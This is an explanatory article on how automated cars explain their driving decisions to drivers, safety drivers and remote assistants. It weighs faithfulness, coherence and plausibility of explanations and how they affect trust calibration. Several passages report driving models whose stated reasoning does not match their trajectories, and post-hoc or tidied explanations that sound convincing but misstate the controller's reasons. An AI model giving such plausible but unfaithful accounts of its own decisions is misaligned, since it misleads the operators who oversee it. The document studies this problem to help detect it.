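# Explanations and operator trust in automated driving: matching the controller's actions and making logical sense

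## Who operates an automated car, and what an explanation tells them

In an automated car, software does some or all of the driving. It uses cameras, and often radar and lidar (a laser scanner), to work out what is nearby, then steers, brakes and accelerates. People still supervise most of these cars or help them remotely, and engineers have built systems that give those people explanations, such as a line of text on a screen, a spoken phrase or a highlighted patch of the camera image. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), defines an explanation as any intelligible piece of information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. Researchers usually recommend explanations as a way to build trust, but one proposal is that an explanation deserves trust only if it is consistent with what the driving software did and makes logical sense.

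### Three kinds of operator

An operator is the person responsible for supervising or helping an automated car. An operator's duties depend on how much of the driving the software does. The usual scale for this is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE, the standards body for vehicle engineers. Level 0 is no automation. At Level 1 the software handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while a human driver watches the road. From Level 3 upwards the software does the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 car still needs a person who will take over on request, a Level 4 car needs nobody within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. SAE assigns roles based on how the system is designed rather than what the person does, so someone who ignores the road with a Level 1 system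 running is still the driver.

The operator most readers will have met is the driver of a partly automated car. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), hands-free Level 2 systems, which leave responsibility with the driver, are spreading, while BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's 7 Series facelift and Mercedes-Benz looks likely to do much the same. The driver always chooses between letting the car drive and taking over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says a Level 2 driver must monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. The driver therefore has no guaranteed number of seconds in which to take over, and the time available depends on the situation.

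Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 30 metres ahead. The car will reach the crossing in 2.2 seconds. If it has not begun to brake after one second, 16 metres remain, and stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. After a second and a half, 9 metres remain, and stopping would require 10.5 m/s², more than most tyres can manage even on a dry road. So the driver has about one second to notice that the car is not braking and respond. People read roughly four words a second, so "Braking because a pedestrian is on the crossing" takes about two seconds to read. A written explanation can therefore hardly help the driver decide in time. It can change what the driver expects at the next crossing by changing their mental model, which is the picture of how the car works that they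 use to predict what it will do.

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test car, typically one that its developers later mean to run without a driver. Safety drivers have the same few seconds to take over as ordinary drivers of automated cars, but their job is slightly different. Waiting too long may lead to a crash, but taking over early spoils the test because nobody learns whether the software would have handled the situation. Omeiza and colleagues use a related category, "auxiliary driver", for a person in the car who can take part in the driving.

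Remote assistants work from an office and mostly help Level 4 cars that have nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2024), which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its assistants respond to requests from the driving software but do not watch cars continuously, and that the software may reject their advice. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* quotes Waymo as saying that an assistant can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a certain lane, or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

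Remote assistants have more time than drivers. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (Business Day, 2026), a Reuters report on the company's letter to Congress, gives the average wait between request and advice as "a matter of seconds" and adds that the car mostly resolves the problem without help. Little of the wait is network delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies, found average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. The assistant presumably spends the rest of the wait looking at the scene and deciding, so there is time to read at least a sentence about why the car has stopped.

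More time does not make the decision safe. All seven companies told the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But the same report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Some companies also allow remote driving, which SAE treats as a different function. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Standards for the work are recent. In August, the industry consortium AVSC (2026) published guidance on training remote assistants, including guidance on interface design.

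### One braking decision, module by module

Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide the software into perception, localisation, planning and control. All four are involved in the stop at the crossing, so an explanation of the stop could be about any of them.

Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. In this case, the list includes a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, walking into the lane. Localisation places the car on its map, which shows a crossing at that spot. The planner then compares possible trajectories, which are paths with timing for the next few seconds. Holding the present speed would bring the car to the crossing while the pedestrian is on it, and swerving would take it into the oncoming lane. The planner selects braking at 4 m/s², which would stop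 the car in 24 metres, 6 metres before the pedestrian, after about three and a half seconds.

The tracking module carries out the planned trajectory. Many times a second, it compares the car's speed and position with the plan and adjusts the brakes and steering to correct any difference. It has no information about the pedestrian. An operator given an explanation from this module could learn only that the car was going faster than planned.

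Many cars also have a rule-based backup, such as automatic emergency braking, that runs separately from the planner and can override it. A simple version divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes hard whenever the result falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds, for example, the backup would act in this scene with 17 metres left if the planner hadn't braked by then. SAE leaves emergency braking out of its levels because it intervenes only for a moment, though it counts crash avoidance as part of the driving system at Levels 3 to 5. Because the backup can override the planner, an explanation based on the planner's choice can be wrong. If the planner selects a trajectory past the pedestrian but the backup stops the car, the explanation describes a manoeuvre that never happened.

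Engineers normally use "control" for the tracking step, and Atakishiyev and colleagues define it as the execution of planned motions. Some writers on explanation use "controller" more broadly, for whatever software decides the action, and the word has that sense from here on. In a car built from separate modules, the controller is usually the planner, but when the backup overrides the planner, the backup is the controller for that action. Some newer designs have no separate planner. A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory, so it is both the controller and the source of the explanation.

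### What a message can convey

*Explainability*, a guidance page for the car industry by Omeiza and Kunze, sorts explanations into four types by the question each one answers. A "What" message describes the action, as in "The car is stopping." It gives no cause, so it barely counts as an explanation under the survey's definition, but an operator can compare it with the car's movement. A "Why" message adds the reason, as in "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing." A "Why Not" message tells the operator why the car did not keep going, and a "What If" message tells them what it would have done in a different scene, as in "With nobody on the crossing, the car would have kept its speed."

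That last kind of message commits its designer to the most, because it predicts what would have happened in a case that did not occur. In simulation, an engineer can check the prediction with a counterfactual test, which changes one thing, such as an object in the scene or a sentence of the reasoning, to see whether the output changes. Here the engineer would delete the pedestrian and run the scene again.

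Messages can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to add a white delivery van to the scene, stopped half across the lane just beyond the crossing. The car brakes to a stop.

| Property | What it requires | A message that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the action | The manoeuvre that the explanation states is the one the car carries out | "Slowing down to pass behind the pedestrian" |
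| Causal faithfulness | The controller's decision really depended on the stated reason | "Stopping for the pedestrian", when perception had missed the pedestrian and the planner stopped for the van |
| Grounding | What the explanation says about the scene is true of the scene | "Stopping for a cyclist on the crossing" |
| Logical coherence | The parts do not contradict each other, and the stated reasons support the stated action | "The crossing and the road beyond it are clear, so the car is stopping" |
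| Plausibility | People find the explanation convincing, whether or not it is true | "Stopping because the van is white" |

Consistency with the controller requires both agreement with the action and causal faithfulness. The table's second message agrees with the action but is not causally faithful. The car does stop, and there is a pedestrian, but the stated reason is wrong. An operator would still find that message highly plausible. Most people would reject the message about the white van, yet it could be a faithful account of a badly trained network that had learned to brake for white vehicles.

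An explanation can also be faithful to the planner without being grounded in the scene. If the perception system labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, "stopping for a cyclist" is wrong about the street but correctly reports the information the planner used. A safety driver would probably want to see that message because it exposes the mistake.

Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers mostly assess faithfulness with quantitative methods, such as altering the input and observing the behaviour, and assess plausibility and trust with user studies. They add that research on automated driving has mostly relied on user studies. As a result, there is more evidence about whether people like explanations than about whether the explanations are faithful.

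Faithfulness is most obviously in doubt for a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a process that took no part in the decision, whether it runs afterwards or alongside. For example, a separate language model may take the camera images and the braking as input and write a sentence explaining why the car braked. The sentence may be right, but the setup doesn't ensure that it matches how the controller made the decision.

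### Trust and reliance

Most writers on automated cars take their account of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the driver leaves the car to drive or takes over. The review places trust and reliance at different points in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Other factors intervene along the way, including workload, self-confidence and shortage of time, so a driver who distrusts the car may still let it drive while dealing with children fighting in the back seat.

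A questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores.

Calibrated trust matches the automation's ability to handle the situation. Over-trust exceeds that ability and leads to what Lee and See call misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust, which they call "distrust", falls short of the automation's ability and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) points out that an under-trusting driver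 keeps control even where the automation would drive more safely.

Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that large changes in capability should produce large changes in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments. If a car detects pedestrians well on a dry afternoon and badly on a wet night, a driver who trusts it moderately in both conditions trusts it too little in the afternoon and too much at night. A driver who trusts the car's lane-keeping because of its good record should not extend that trust to its behaviour at crossings.

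Lee and See sort the information on which people base trust into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A "Why" message is mainly information about process, from which the operator draws conclusions about future performance. If the message misstates the process, those conclusions are unfounded. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such conclusions clash with what the person observes, or with each other. This prediction concerns people's attitudes, and it applies only when they can see the clash. If a car stops at an occupied crossing but is actually responding to a van, the operator cannot see that from the driving seat.

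Trust is warranted when it is based on evidence that the car and what its explanations state are reliable in the stated conditions. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the car's reliability, which can happen by luck. A driver may trust a car at crossings exactly as much as its record justifies, but only because the messages on the screen sound sensible, and would have trusted a worse car with the same messages just as much. For the car at the crossing, the stated conditions might be daylight, a dry road and speeds up to 50 km/h, and results from dry afternoons would not justify trusting it on a wet night.

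## Why an explanation should match the car's action and also make sense

The argument for requiring both consistency with the controller and logical coherence is about prediction. An operator has to anticipate what the car will do, and explanations affect what they anticipate. The argument has five premises:

1. The operator predicts the car's behaviour from a mental model, and uses the predictions to decide when to leave the car alone and when to step in.
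2. Explanations change the mental model.
3. A false explanation therefore leads to wrong predictions.
4. An incoherent explanation leads to no predictions that the operator can use.
5. An explanation that leads to wrong predictions, or to none, gives the operator no good reason to trust the car.

If all five premises hold, an explanation should earn trust only when it is consistent with the controller and coherent. The first three premises are empirical claims about people. The fourth is partly logical, because a message that supports both slowing and not slowing gives no basis for predicting either. However, people may believe whichever half they find more likely. The fifth follows from the meaning of warranted trust.

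Some evidence from driving supports the second premise. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) ran an explanation method on a real self-driving car and reported that the explanations refined the driver's mental model.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the third premise in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, though not on driving. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a highlight meant to mark the part a simulated AI had used to put the curve into one of two classes. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class. Those who saw correctly placed highlights were right 69.0% of the time. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlights partly off target. Accuracy was 62.5% with 85% of the highlight in the right place, 54.4% with 70%, and 52.5% with 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive,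 and there was no meaningful difference between the 70% and 55% groups, so explanations may stop helping below some threshold of correctness.

This supports a weaker premise than the argument uses. Misplaced highlights left people guessing, probably because they marked an uninformative part of the curve. A false reason on a car's screen is more specific, so it might lead the driver to one particular wrong prediction. The experiment did not test this. Many participants also stayed near 50% with perfect explanations, so the second premise seems to hold only for some people. Drivers can also check part of an explanation by looking through the windscreen, whereas these participants had nothing to check against.

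### One stop at a crossing, explained five ways

Suppose again that the car is approaching the pedestrian on the crossing, with the white van stopped just beyond. Perception misses the pedestrian and labels the van as a bus. The planner brakes for any stationary vehicle in the lane and aims to stop 7 metres short of it. The back of the van is 5 metres past the near edge of the crossing. The car therefore stops 2 metres before the crossing, and the pedestrian is safe only because of where the van happens to be.

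Each message below describes this same stop. The first passes every test and each of the others fails exactly one.

| Message | Test it fails | What the operator would wrongly expect next |
|---|---|---|
| "Slowing because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane" | None | Nothing. The operator rightly expects the car to slow for a blocked lane |
| "Moving out to pass a stationary vehicle in the lane" | Agreement with the action | The car will cross into the oncoming lane. In fact it stays in its lane and stops |
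| "Slowing because a pedestrian is on the crossing" | Causal faithfulness | The car will slow for the next pedestrian. In fact, if no van is there, it will keep its speed |
| "Slowing because a bus is blocking the lane" | Grounding | The bus will soon pull away. In fact the van stays put and the car waits behind it |
| "A stationary vehicle is blocking the lane, so the car can keep its speed. The car is slowing." | Logical coherence | Nothing definite. One half of the message suggests that the car will slow for the next blocked lane and the other half suggests that it won't |

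The message about the pedestrian is the most dangerous, and most people would also find it the most convincing. At the next crossing, the driver will have about one second to notice that the car isn't braking, and the message has given them a reason to wait. The first message doesn't mention the pedestrian, which might make an attentive driver wonder whether the planner took the pedestrian into account. This is only a hint, because a short message may omit things that the planner did consider. The message "With the lane clear, the car would have kept its speed" would make it explicit that the car did not slow for the pedestrian.

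An operator can see when the car's action doesn't match its explanation, though possibly too late. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined 155 scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA, stated that it would move left or right. The trajectory went to the stated side in only 71 of them, which is no better than chance. They argue that the sentence about slowing for a pedestrian implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of it. A driver can't confirm either of these by watching the car brake.

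The bus message is a less serious failure. It describes the vehicle wrongly, but the driver can still use it to predict what the car will do, because a planner with a bus on its list will wait as it would for a bus. The driver can also see that the vehicle is a van.

A message that fails only on coherence is hard to write. If a message describes the lane as both blocked and clear, one of those descriptions must be false, so the message also fails on grounding. The message in the table gets the facts and the manoeuvre right, but its reasoning from one to the other is wrong.

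An explanation can be true, faithful and coherent without being useful. For example, "Slowing because of something ahead" gives the driver almost no information for predicting what the car will do.

### Where the consistency requirement comes from

In research on driving, the requirement goes back at least to Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify the behaviour after the fact. Explaining a car's behaviour, they say, can get users to accept the car, let them understand and anticipate what it does, and help the car and its users communicate. They argue that rationalisations can help with acceptance but are less helpful for the other two purposes. This is roughly premise 3. An account that doesn't depend on how the car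 decided can reassure people but is a poor guide to what the car will do next.

In one of their examples, the controller, a neural network, was attending to a vehicle in front. The introspective version of their system generated the explanation "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the version that produced rationalisations generated "because it's turning to the right".

However, their experiment doesn't show that the introspective explanations were more faithful. The system learned to write explanations from sentences by people who had watched dashcam videos of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are rationalisations, and that human annotators can't provide a true record of the controller's reasons. Three judges rated explanations for 250 stretches of video. At least two judges accepted 66.0% of the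 explanations from one introspective version, 62.4% from the other and 64.0% of the rationalisations, so the better introspective version led the rationalisations by five stretches. The judges were deciding whether an explanation fitted the video, so they would presumably have accepted "because a pedestrian is on the crossing" for the stop described above.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why this kind of rating cannot measure faithfulness. Their argument is about language software but also applies to cars. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they cannot judge its faithfulness by reading it, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with a human-written "correct" answer doesn't help, since a faithful method has to explain wrong decisions as well as right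 ones. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the software reached it.

They also describe an invented system that poses a problem for premise 3. It explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The explanations are always false, yet people who use the system do better because they learn to reject answers that come with highlighted punctuation. A car could similarly show fluent reasons when its planner is working well and garbled ones when it is failing, and drivers would learn to take over when they saw garbled reasons.

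So a false explanation can help the driver guess whether the car is handling the situation, but only while garbled text goes along with bad driving. The content would still mislead anyone who believed it. If the planner does produce a usable signal of trouble, a plain warning light would pass it on without the false reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. For the car, this might mean "faithful enough at crossings in daylight". They don't expect perfect faithfulness from any method, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so will always be inaccurate for some inputs. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that small inaccuracies may do little harm, but a threshold from highlighted curves shouldn't be applied to messages about pedestrians.

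### The case for coherence

Far fewer people have argued for coherence as a requirement in its own right. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case. It studies driving VLAs that write a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre before producing a trajectory. Earlier work mostly checked whether the trajectory matched the text. Foutter and colleagues think this check is necessary but too weak, because a model can name the right manoeuvre after steps that contradict each other or have nothing to do with the scene. An operator who learned from those steps would learn faulty reasoning, even when the named manoeuvre was correct.

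They also expect coherent reasoning to help the car in rare situations, where it has few examples to imitate. To test this, they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. A model they had trained for consistency responded properly in both its reasoning and its trajectory in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which is very weak evidence.

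Their more ambitious claim links coherence to faithfulness. They call a model mechanistically faithful if its written steps really carry the decision, so that altering one step changes the action only by way of the steps that follow. They then pick five pairs of items to compare, such as the scene description with the justification, and the justification with the trajectory. Each pair scores 1 if the later item is consistent with the earlier one and 0 if not, and the score for the whole is the product:

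*F* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅

A single inconsistent pair therefore reduces *F* to 0. They propose that a mechanistically faithful model always scores 1 if the scoring is perfect. If so, an incoherent explanation cannot be faithful, and checking coherence is an easy way to catch unfaithful ones.

They state that the reverse doesn't hold, since a model may write five consistent items and compute its trajectory in some other way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the same point about language models, whose explanations can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computation that influenced the output. Coherence on its own is arguably a hazard, because it helps make a false explanation convincing.

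### When the controller's own reasoning makes no sense

The proposition has a gap because its proof assumes that each step a model generates is a sensible consequence of the previous one. A badly trained model may not meet this assumption. For example, a driving VLA might learn one link backwards, so that it writes "keep speed" when its scene description reads "the lane is blocked" and "slow down" when the description reads "the lane is clear". The trajectory follows whatever the model wrote. If an engineer edits the description, the manoeuvre changes, but only through the written steps. This model is mechanistically faithful by the definition above, but the scene description and the next step are inconsistent, so *F* is 0.

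A faithful explanation is therefore certain to be coherent only if the controller reasons sensibly, and an operator wants to find out, among other things, whether it does. The two requirements conflict for the backwards model, because any coherent account of its decision will be unfaithful. If a language model tidies the text before it reaches the screen, the driver reads "Slowing to be careful near the crossing" and cannot see the fault. Training could also hide faults. Foutter and colleagues reward their model for consistent text, which may fix the reasoning or only the wording, and a higher consistency score is compatible with either.

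One could reply that an explanation only has to be faithful, and that it is the controller that has to make sense. On this view, an incoherent but faithful message is a good explanation of a bad controller, and the operator should respond by distrusting the car. Premise 4 would then be too strong, because such a message does support one useful prediction, that the car may do something senseless in similar scenes.

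This works only if the operator knows that the message is faithful. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether a muddled message comes from a muddled controller or from a sound controller with a bad text generator. Simplification could also make a message seem muddled. A planner may weigh thirty considerations, and a message that mentions only two of them may look like a non sequitur even though the full calculation was sensible.

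Another reply is that the explanation can state the incoherence clearly. "The car is slowing, although its own reasoning pointed to keeping speed" is a coherent and faithful description of an incoherent decision. Accident investigators often write such sentences. But something must first detect the incoherence. Foutter and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it scored 0.87 on balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on consistent pairs and on inconsistent ones. If it did equally well on both, it would wrongly flag 13 of every 100 consistent pairs, and a driver would soon ignore a warning that went off so often.

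How to report the incoherence also depends on the reader. A driver with one second to act cannot use a sentence about the planner's reasoning, and would be better served by a short takeover alert that goes off only in clear cases. A remote assistant has time to read that the car's reasons don't support its plan, and could look harder at the scene before giving advice. A safety driver's employer needs the unedited text in the log, where an engineer would find the backwards link. A tidied version presented as the controller's reasoning helps none of them. It is better to keep a faithful message that makes no sense than a sensible one that isn't faithful, even when the faithful message shouldn't be shown on the screen.

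### Should explanations build trust at all?

The stop at the crossing shows the problem with using explanations to build trust, which is the usual reason for recommending them. "Slowing because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane" is the only message in the table that passes every test, but a driver who can see the pedestrian should trust the car less after reading it. "Slowing because a pedestrian is on the crossing" would probably raise their trust. If a company chose between the two by asking drivers how much they trusted the car, it would pick the false one.

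Experimental evidence from outside driving suggests that people respond in this way. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people in which showing an AI's reasoning raised trust and agreement with its recommendations. Participants trusted the AI too much and made less use of what they knew and it didn't. In the crossing example, what the driver knows is that there is a pedestrian, because the driver can see them.

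*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes between explaining something to help a listener learn a better internal model and explaining it to justify and persuade. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. An operator needs explanations that help them learn, but a company that sells cars has an obvious interest in explanations that justify and persuade.

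Some researchers already state the goal differently. According to MIT News, the method that Kenny and colleagues tried on a real car is meant to help people anticipate a vehicle's mistakes. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, calls for "justified trust calibration" and notes that users may grow more cautious when a system shows errors or inconsistencies. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it moves trust in the right direction, which means lowering it after a bad decision.

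Lower trust isn't always better. A driver who reads one truthful message about a missed pedestrian and never uses the lane-keeping again has overreacted, and may be less safe as a result. The message gives them a reason to cover the brake at the next crossing, but not to change what they do on the motorway. Some people would rather set trust by the driving record alone, because one missed pedestrian is little evidence of how often the car misses them. But the record is an average over many crossings, and the driver has to decide about the next one.

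## Choosing how the explanation is produced

The explanation on the operator's screen can come from a program that observes the car from outside, a program that shares part of the controller's view of the road, simulations of what else might have happened, or the controller itself. These sources differ mainly in how the explanation is linked to the controller's decision, and therefore in how much an engineer still has to test once the system works.

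### Commentary learned from outside

In commentary driving, a driver says aloud what they see and what they intend to do. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, modelled automatic explanations on this practice. They recorded the commentary of an expert driving instructor as he drove a research car in London, along with the car's sensor data. In the three hours of video they analysed, he usually announced what he had observed and then what he planned. Once the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks about the surroundings. When several things were happening at once, he mentioned the most relevant. He also mentioned actions he had decided against, such as going round a bus and ending up stuck behind another vehicle.

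To imitate this style, annotators first label the video frame by frame. The labels for each frame become one row in a table with five inputs: the most important road user in each of three lanes (the car's own, the oncoming and the neighbouring), the state of the traffic light, and the car's next planned action. A random forest, which outputs the most common prediction among many decision trees, learns to predict from each row whether the car is stopping, moving, or changing lanes left or right.

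To explain a prediction, the software takes a representative tree from those that voted for the winning action and follows the path of conditions that led to that action. It ranks the conditions by SHAP value, which is the average change in the model's output from adding an input to each possible combination of the other inputs. It keeps the top condition and any others with values close to it, and puts them into a fixed sentence pattern. One result was "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops", where "ego" means the car itself. For a "What If" message, the software finds the condition where the path to the predicted action splits from the path to a different action, and reverses that condition.

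The sentence is faithful to the tree, but the tree isn't the controller, which in this study was the instructor. An engineer who trained the same system on a planner's logs would get a surrogate, a simple model that copies the outputs of a more complicated one. Suppose a planner brakes for stationary vehicles and never for pedestrians. In its logs, the vehicle ahead has usually stopped for the pedestrian too, so pedestrians and stationary vehicles tend to appear together, and a tree can predict the planner's stops about equally well from either. If the tree happens to use the pedestrian, the commentary will describe the tree correctly but wrongly attribute the planner's stops to pedestrians, and measuring the tree's accuracy on ordinary traffic won't reveal the error.

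The explanation may also fail to match the car's action. The forest predicted the right action for 75% of test frames. That score may be too high, because Omeiza and colleagues split the frames at random, so frames from a single stop could appear in both the training and the test data. In one case, the commentary ended "so ego moves straight" while the car was changing lanes to the right. An automated car's controller selects the manoeuvre, so the system can easily withhold any commentary whose predicted action differs from the real one. On these figures, that would remove about a quarter of the messages.

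The fixed sentence pattern prevents garbled grammar but not bad reasoning. In one case, the system explained a left lane change by saying that the car next planned to move right. The actual reason was that the car's lane led into roadside buildings, but the labels left out static objects. The system also gives each explanation an uncertainty score. Scores ranged from 0 to 1.46, and this explanation scored 0, the most certain value possible, so an engineer could not have used the score to filter it out.

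Twenty drivers with UK licences judged explanations for twelve short clips and noticed that those for lane changes were weak. On average, 14 drivers rated the reason given for a stop as fully correct, but only 2.3 did so for a right lane change.

### Sharing the controller's attention

Four years earlier, Kim and colleagues had tried to connect the text to the controller by making both look at the same parts of the image. To their knowledge, nobody had previously combined attention and written explanations to justify the decisions of a real-time neural controller. Their controller learned from dashcam video to reproduce human drivers' acceleration and changes of course. It turns the latest four frames into a set of feature vectors *x*ᵢ, one for each region of the image, and gives each region a weight *α*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the controller computes its commands from the weighted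 sum:

*y* = *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + … + *α*ₗ*x*ₗ

Training penalises spreading weight across many regions, so the controller learns to put most of it on a few. A region with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the sum. The weights therefore give a rough map of what could have influenced the command.

A separate network then generates the sentence, using a sequence of frames and the controller's predicted commands. Kim and colleagues built it in several versions. With strong alignment, the text generator receives the controller's own weighted sums and has no other view of the road. With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, and training adds a penalty when these differ from the controller's. If *α*ᶜ are the controller's weights and *α*ʲ the text generator's, the penalty for one frame is a constant times

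Σ *α*ᵢᶜ (ln *α*ᵢᶜ − ln *α*ᵢʲ)

In the version that produces rationalisations, the generator has its own weights and no penalty.

Suppose only two regions matter, and the controller gives the one containing the van a weight of 0.9 and the one containing the pedestrian 0.1. If the text generator uses the same weights, the penalty is 0. If it weights the regions equally, the penalty is 0.37, and if it reverses the weights, 1.76. The penalty applies only during training, so a weakly aligned generator can still attend to the wrong region when the car is on the road. An engineer could calculate the same value while the car is driving and withhold the explanation whenever it is large.

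Strong alignment removes that risk, but the sentence can still give the wrong reason. In the example, the pedestrian's region contributes a tenth of the weighted sum. A generator that has learned that people usually explain stops at crossings by mentioning pedestrians may rely heavily on that tenth. If the pedestrian appears in front of the van from the car's viewpoint, both are in the same region and the weights can't separate them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attention limits the possible reasons but doesn't link a particular action to a particular region.

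The generator learned its wording from BDD-X, a dataset that Kim and colleagues collected for this purpose. It contains 6,984 videos covering 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions. Annotators familiar with American driving rules typed what the driver did and why in separate boxes, for example that the car was changing lanes "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". Training on these sentences makes the output sound sensible, but no step checks that a new sentence is coherent or that it states the manoeuvre the controller has chosen.

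The BDD-X dataset has stayed in use longer than the controller. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 review, describes a successor called BDD-OIA, which takes complicated scenes from BDD-X and adds explanations about the objects that influence the decision. Naming objects makes the explanations easier to check against the scene, but the labels still record what annotators thought mattered to a human driver.

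### Simulating the alternatives

An engineer who can run the planner in simulation has less need to guess at causes from a log. *Cars that Explain*, a blog post from a group that studies explanations for automated cars, advises against surrogate models. The same group's system, CEMA, finds causes by replaying a scene with variations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies CEMA to IGP2, a planner that predicts where other vehicles are going and then searches for the sequence of manoeuvres that best balances journey time, comfort and safety.

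CEMA answers a question such as "Why did you change lanes?" in five steps:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It runs the scene forward 100 times. Other vehicles' goals and paths vary between runs according to the planner's own predictions, with some extra weight on unlikely ones so that they occasionally occur.
3. It describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as whether the vehicle ahead slows down, stops or turns.
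4. It fits a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. The features with the largest weights count as the main causes.
5. A rule-based program turns the top causes into a sentence. Gyevnar and colleagues chose this over a neural text generator partly because neural generators invent things.

CEMA also explains the purpose of an action. For a lane change, it compares outcomes such as average journey time and collisions between runs where the car changed lanes and runs where it did not. In one scene, it first explained a lane change by the shorter journey time. When asked why the journey would be shorter, it cited the slower vehicle ahead.

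Made-up numbers for the car that stops at the crossing can illustrate the ranking. As before, perception has missed the pedestrian and labelled the van as a bus. Suppose the planner's list of objects also includes an oncoming cyclist, and the results of 100 simulated runs are as follows.

| What happens in the simulated run | Runs | Runs in which the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| The "bus" stays where it is | 60 | 57 (95%) |
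| The "bus" pulls away | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| The cyclist slows down | 50 | 31 (62%) |
| The cyclist keeps the same speed | 50 | 30 (60%) |

The stationary vehicle changes the stopping rate by 85 percentage points. The cyclist changes it by only 2, which could easily be chance with so few runs. The explanation is therefore "Stopping because a vehicle is stationary in the lane". CEMA itself applies the same idea but uses regression weights instead of simple differences, so that it can handle many features together.

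The explanation does not count the pedestrian as a cause because the pedestrian is not on the planner's list and so appears in none of the runs. This is correct, but it depends on which list of objects the simulator gives the planner. Many simulators give it a perfect list of everything in the scene. Suppose such a simulator puts the pedestrian on the crossing in half of the runs, whether or not the van stays, and the planner always stops for either of them. The car then stops in all 50 runs with a pedestrian and in 30 of the 50 without, a difference of 40 percentage points. The explanation would wrongly name the pedestrian as a cause of the real stop. To avoid this, the simulation has to start from the objects that the perception system reported at the time, including any mistakes.

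Gyevnar and colleagues did not test this kind of failure, because the planner in their evaluation could observe the scene fully. In four scenes, they found that the causes CEMA selected matched explanations experts had written. They also enlarged the scenes, in one case to 20 vehicles and 180 features, and CEMA still identified the main causes. The ranking was stable when they used fewer runs or cruder predictions of other vehicles.

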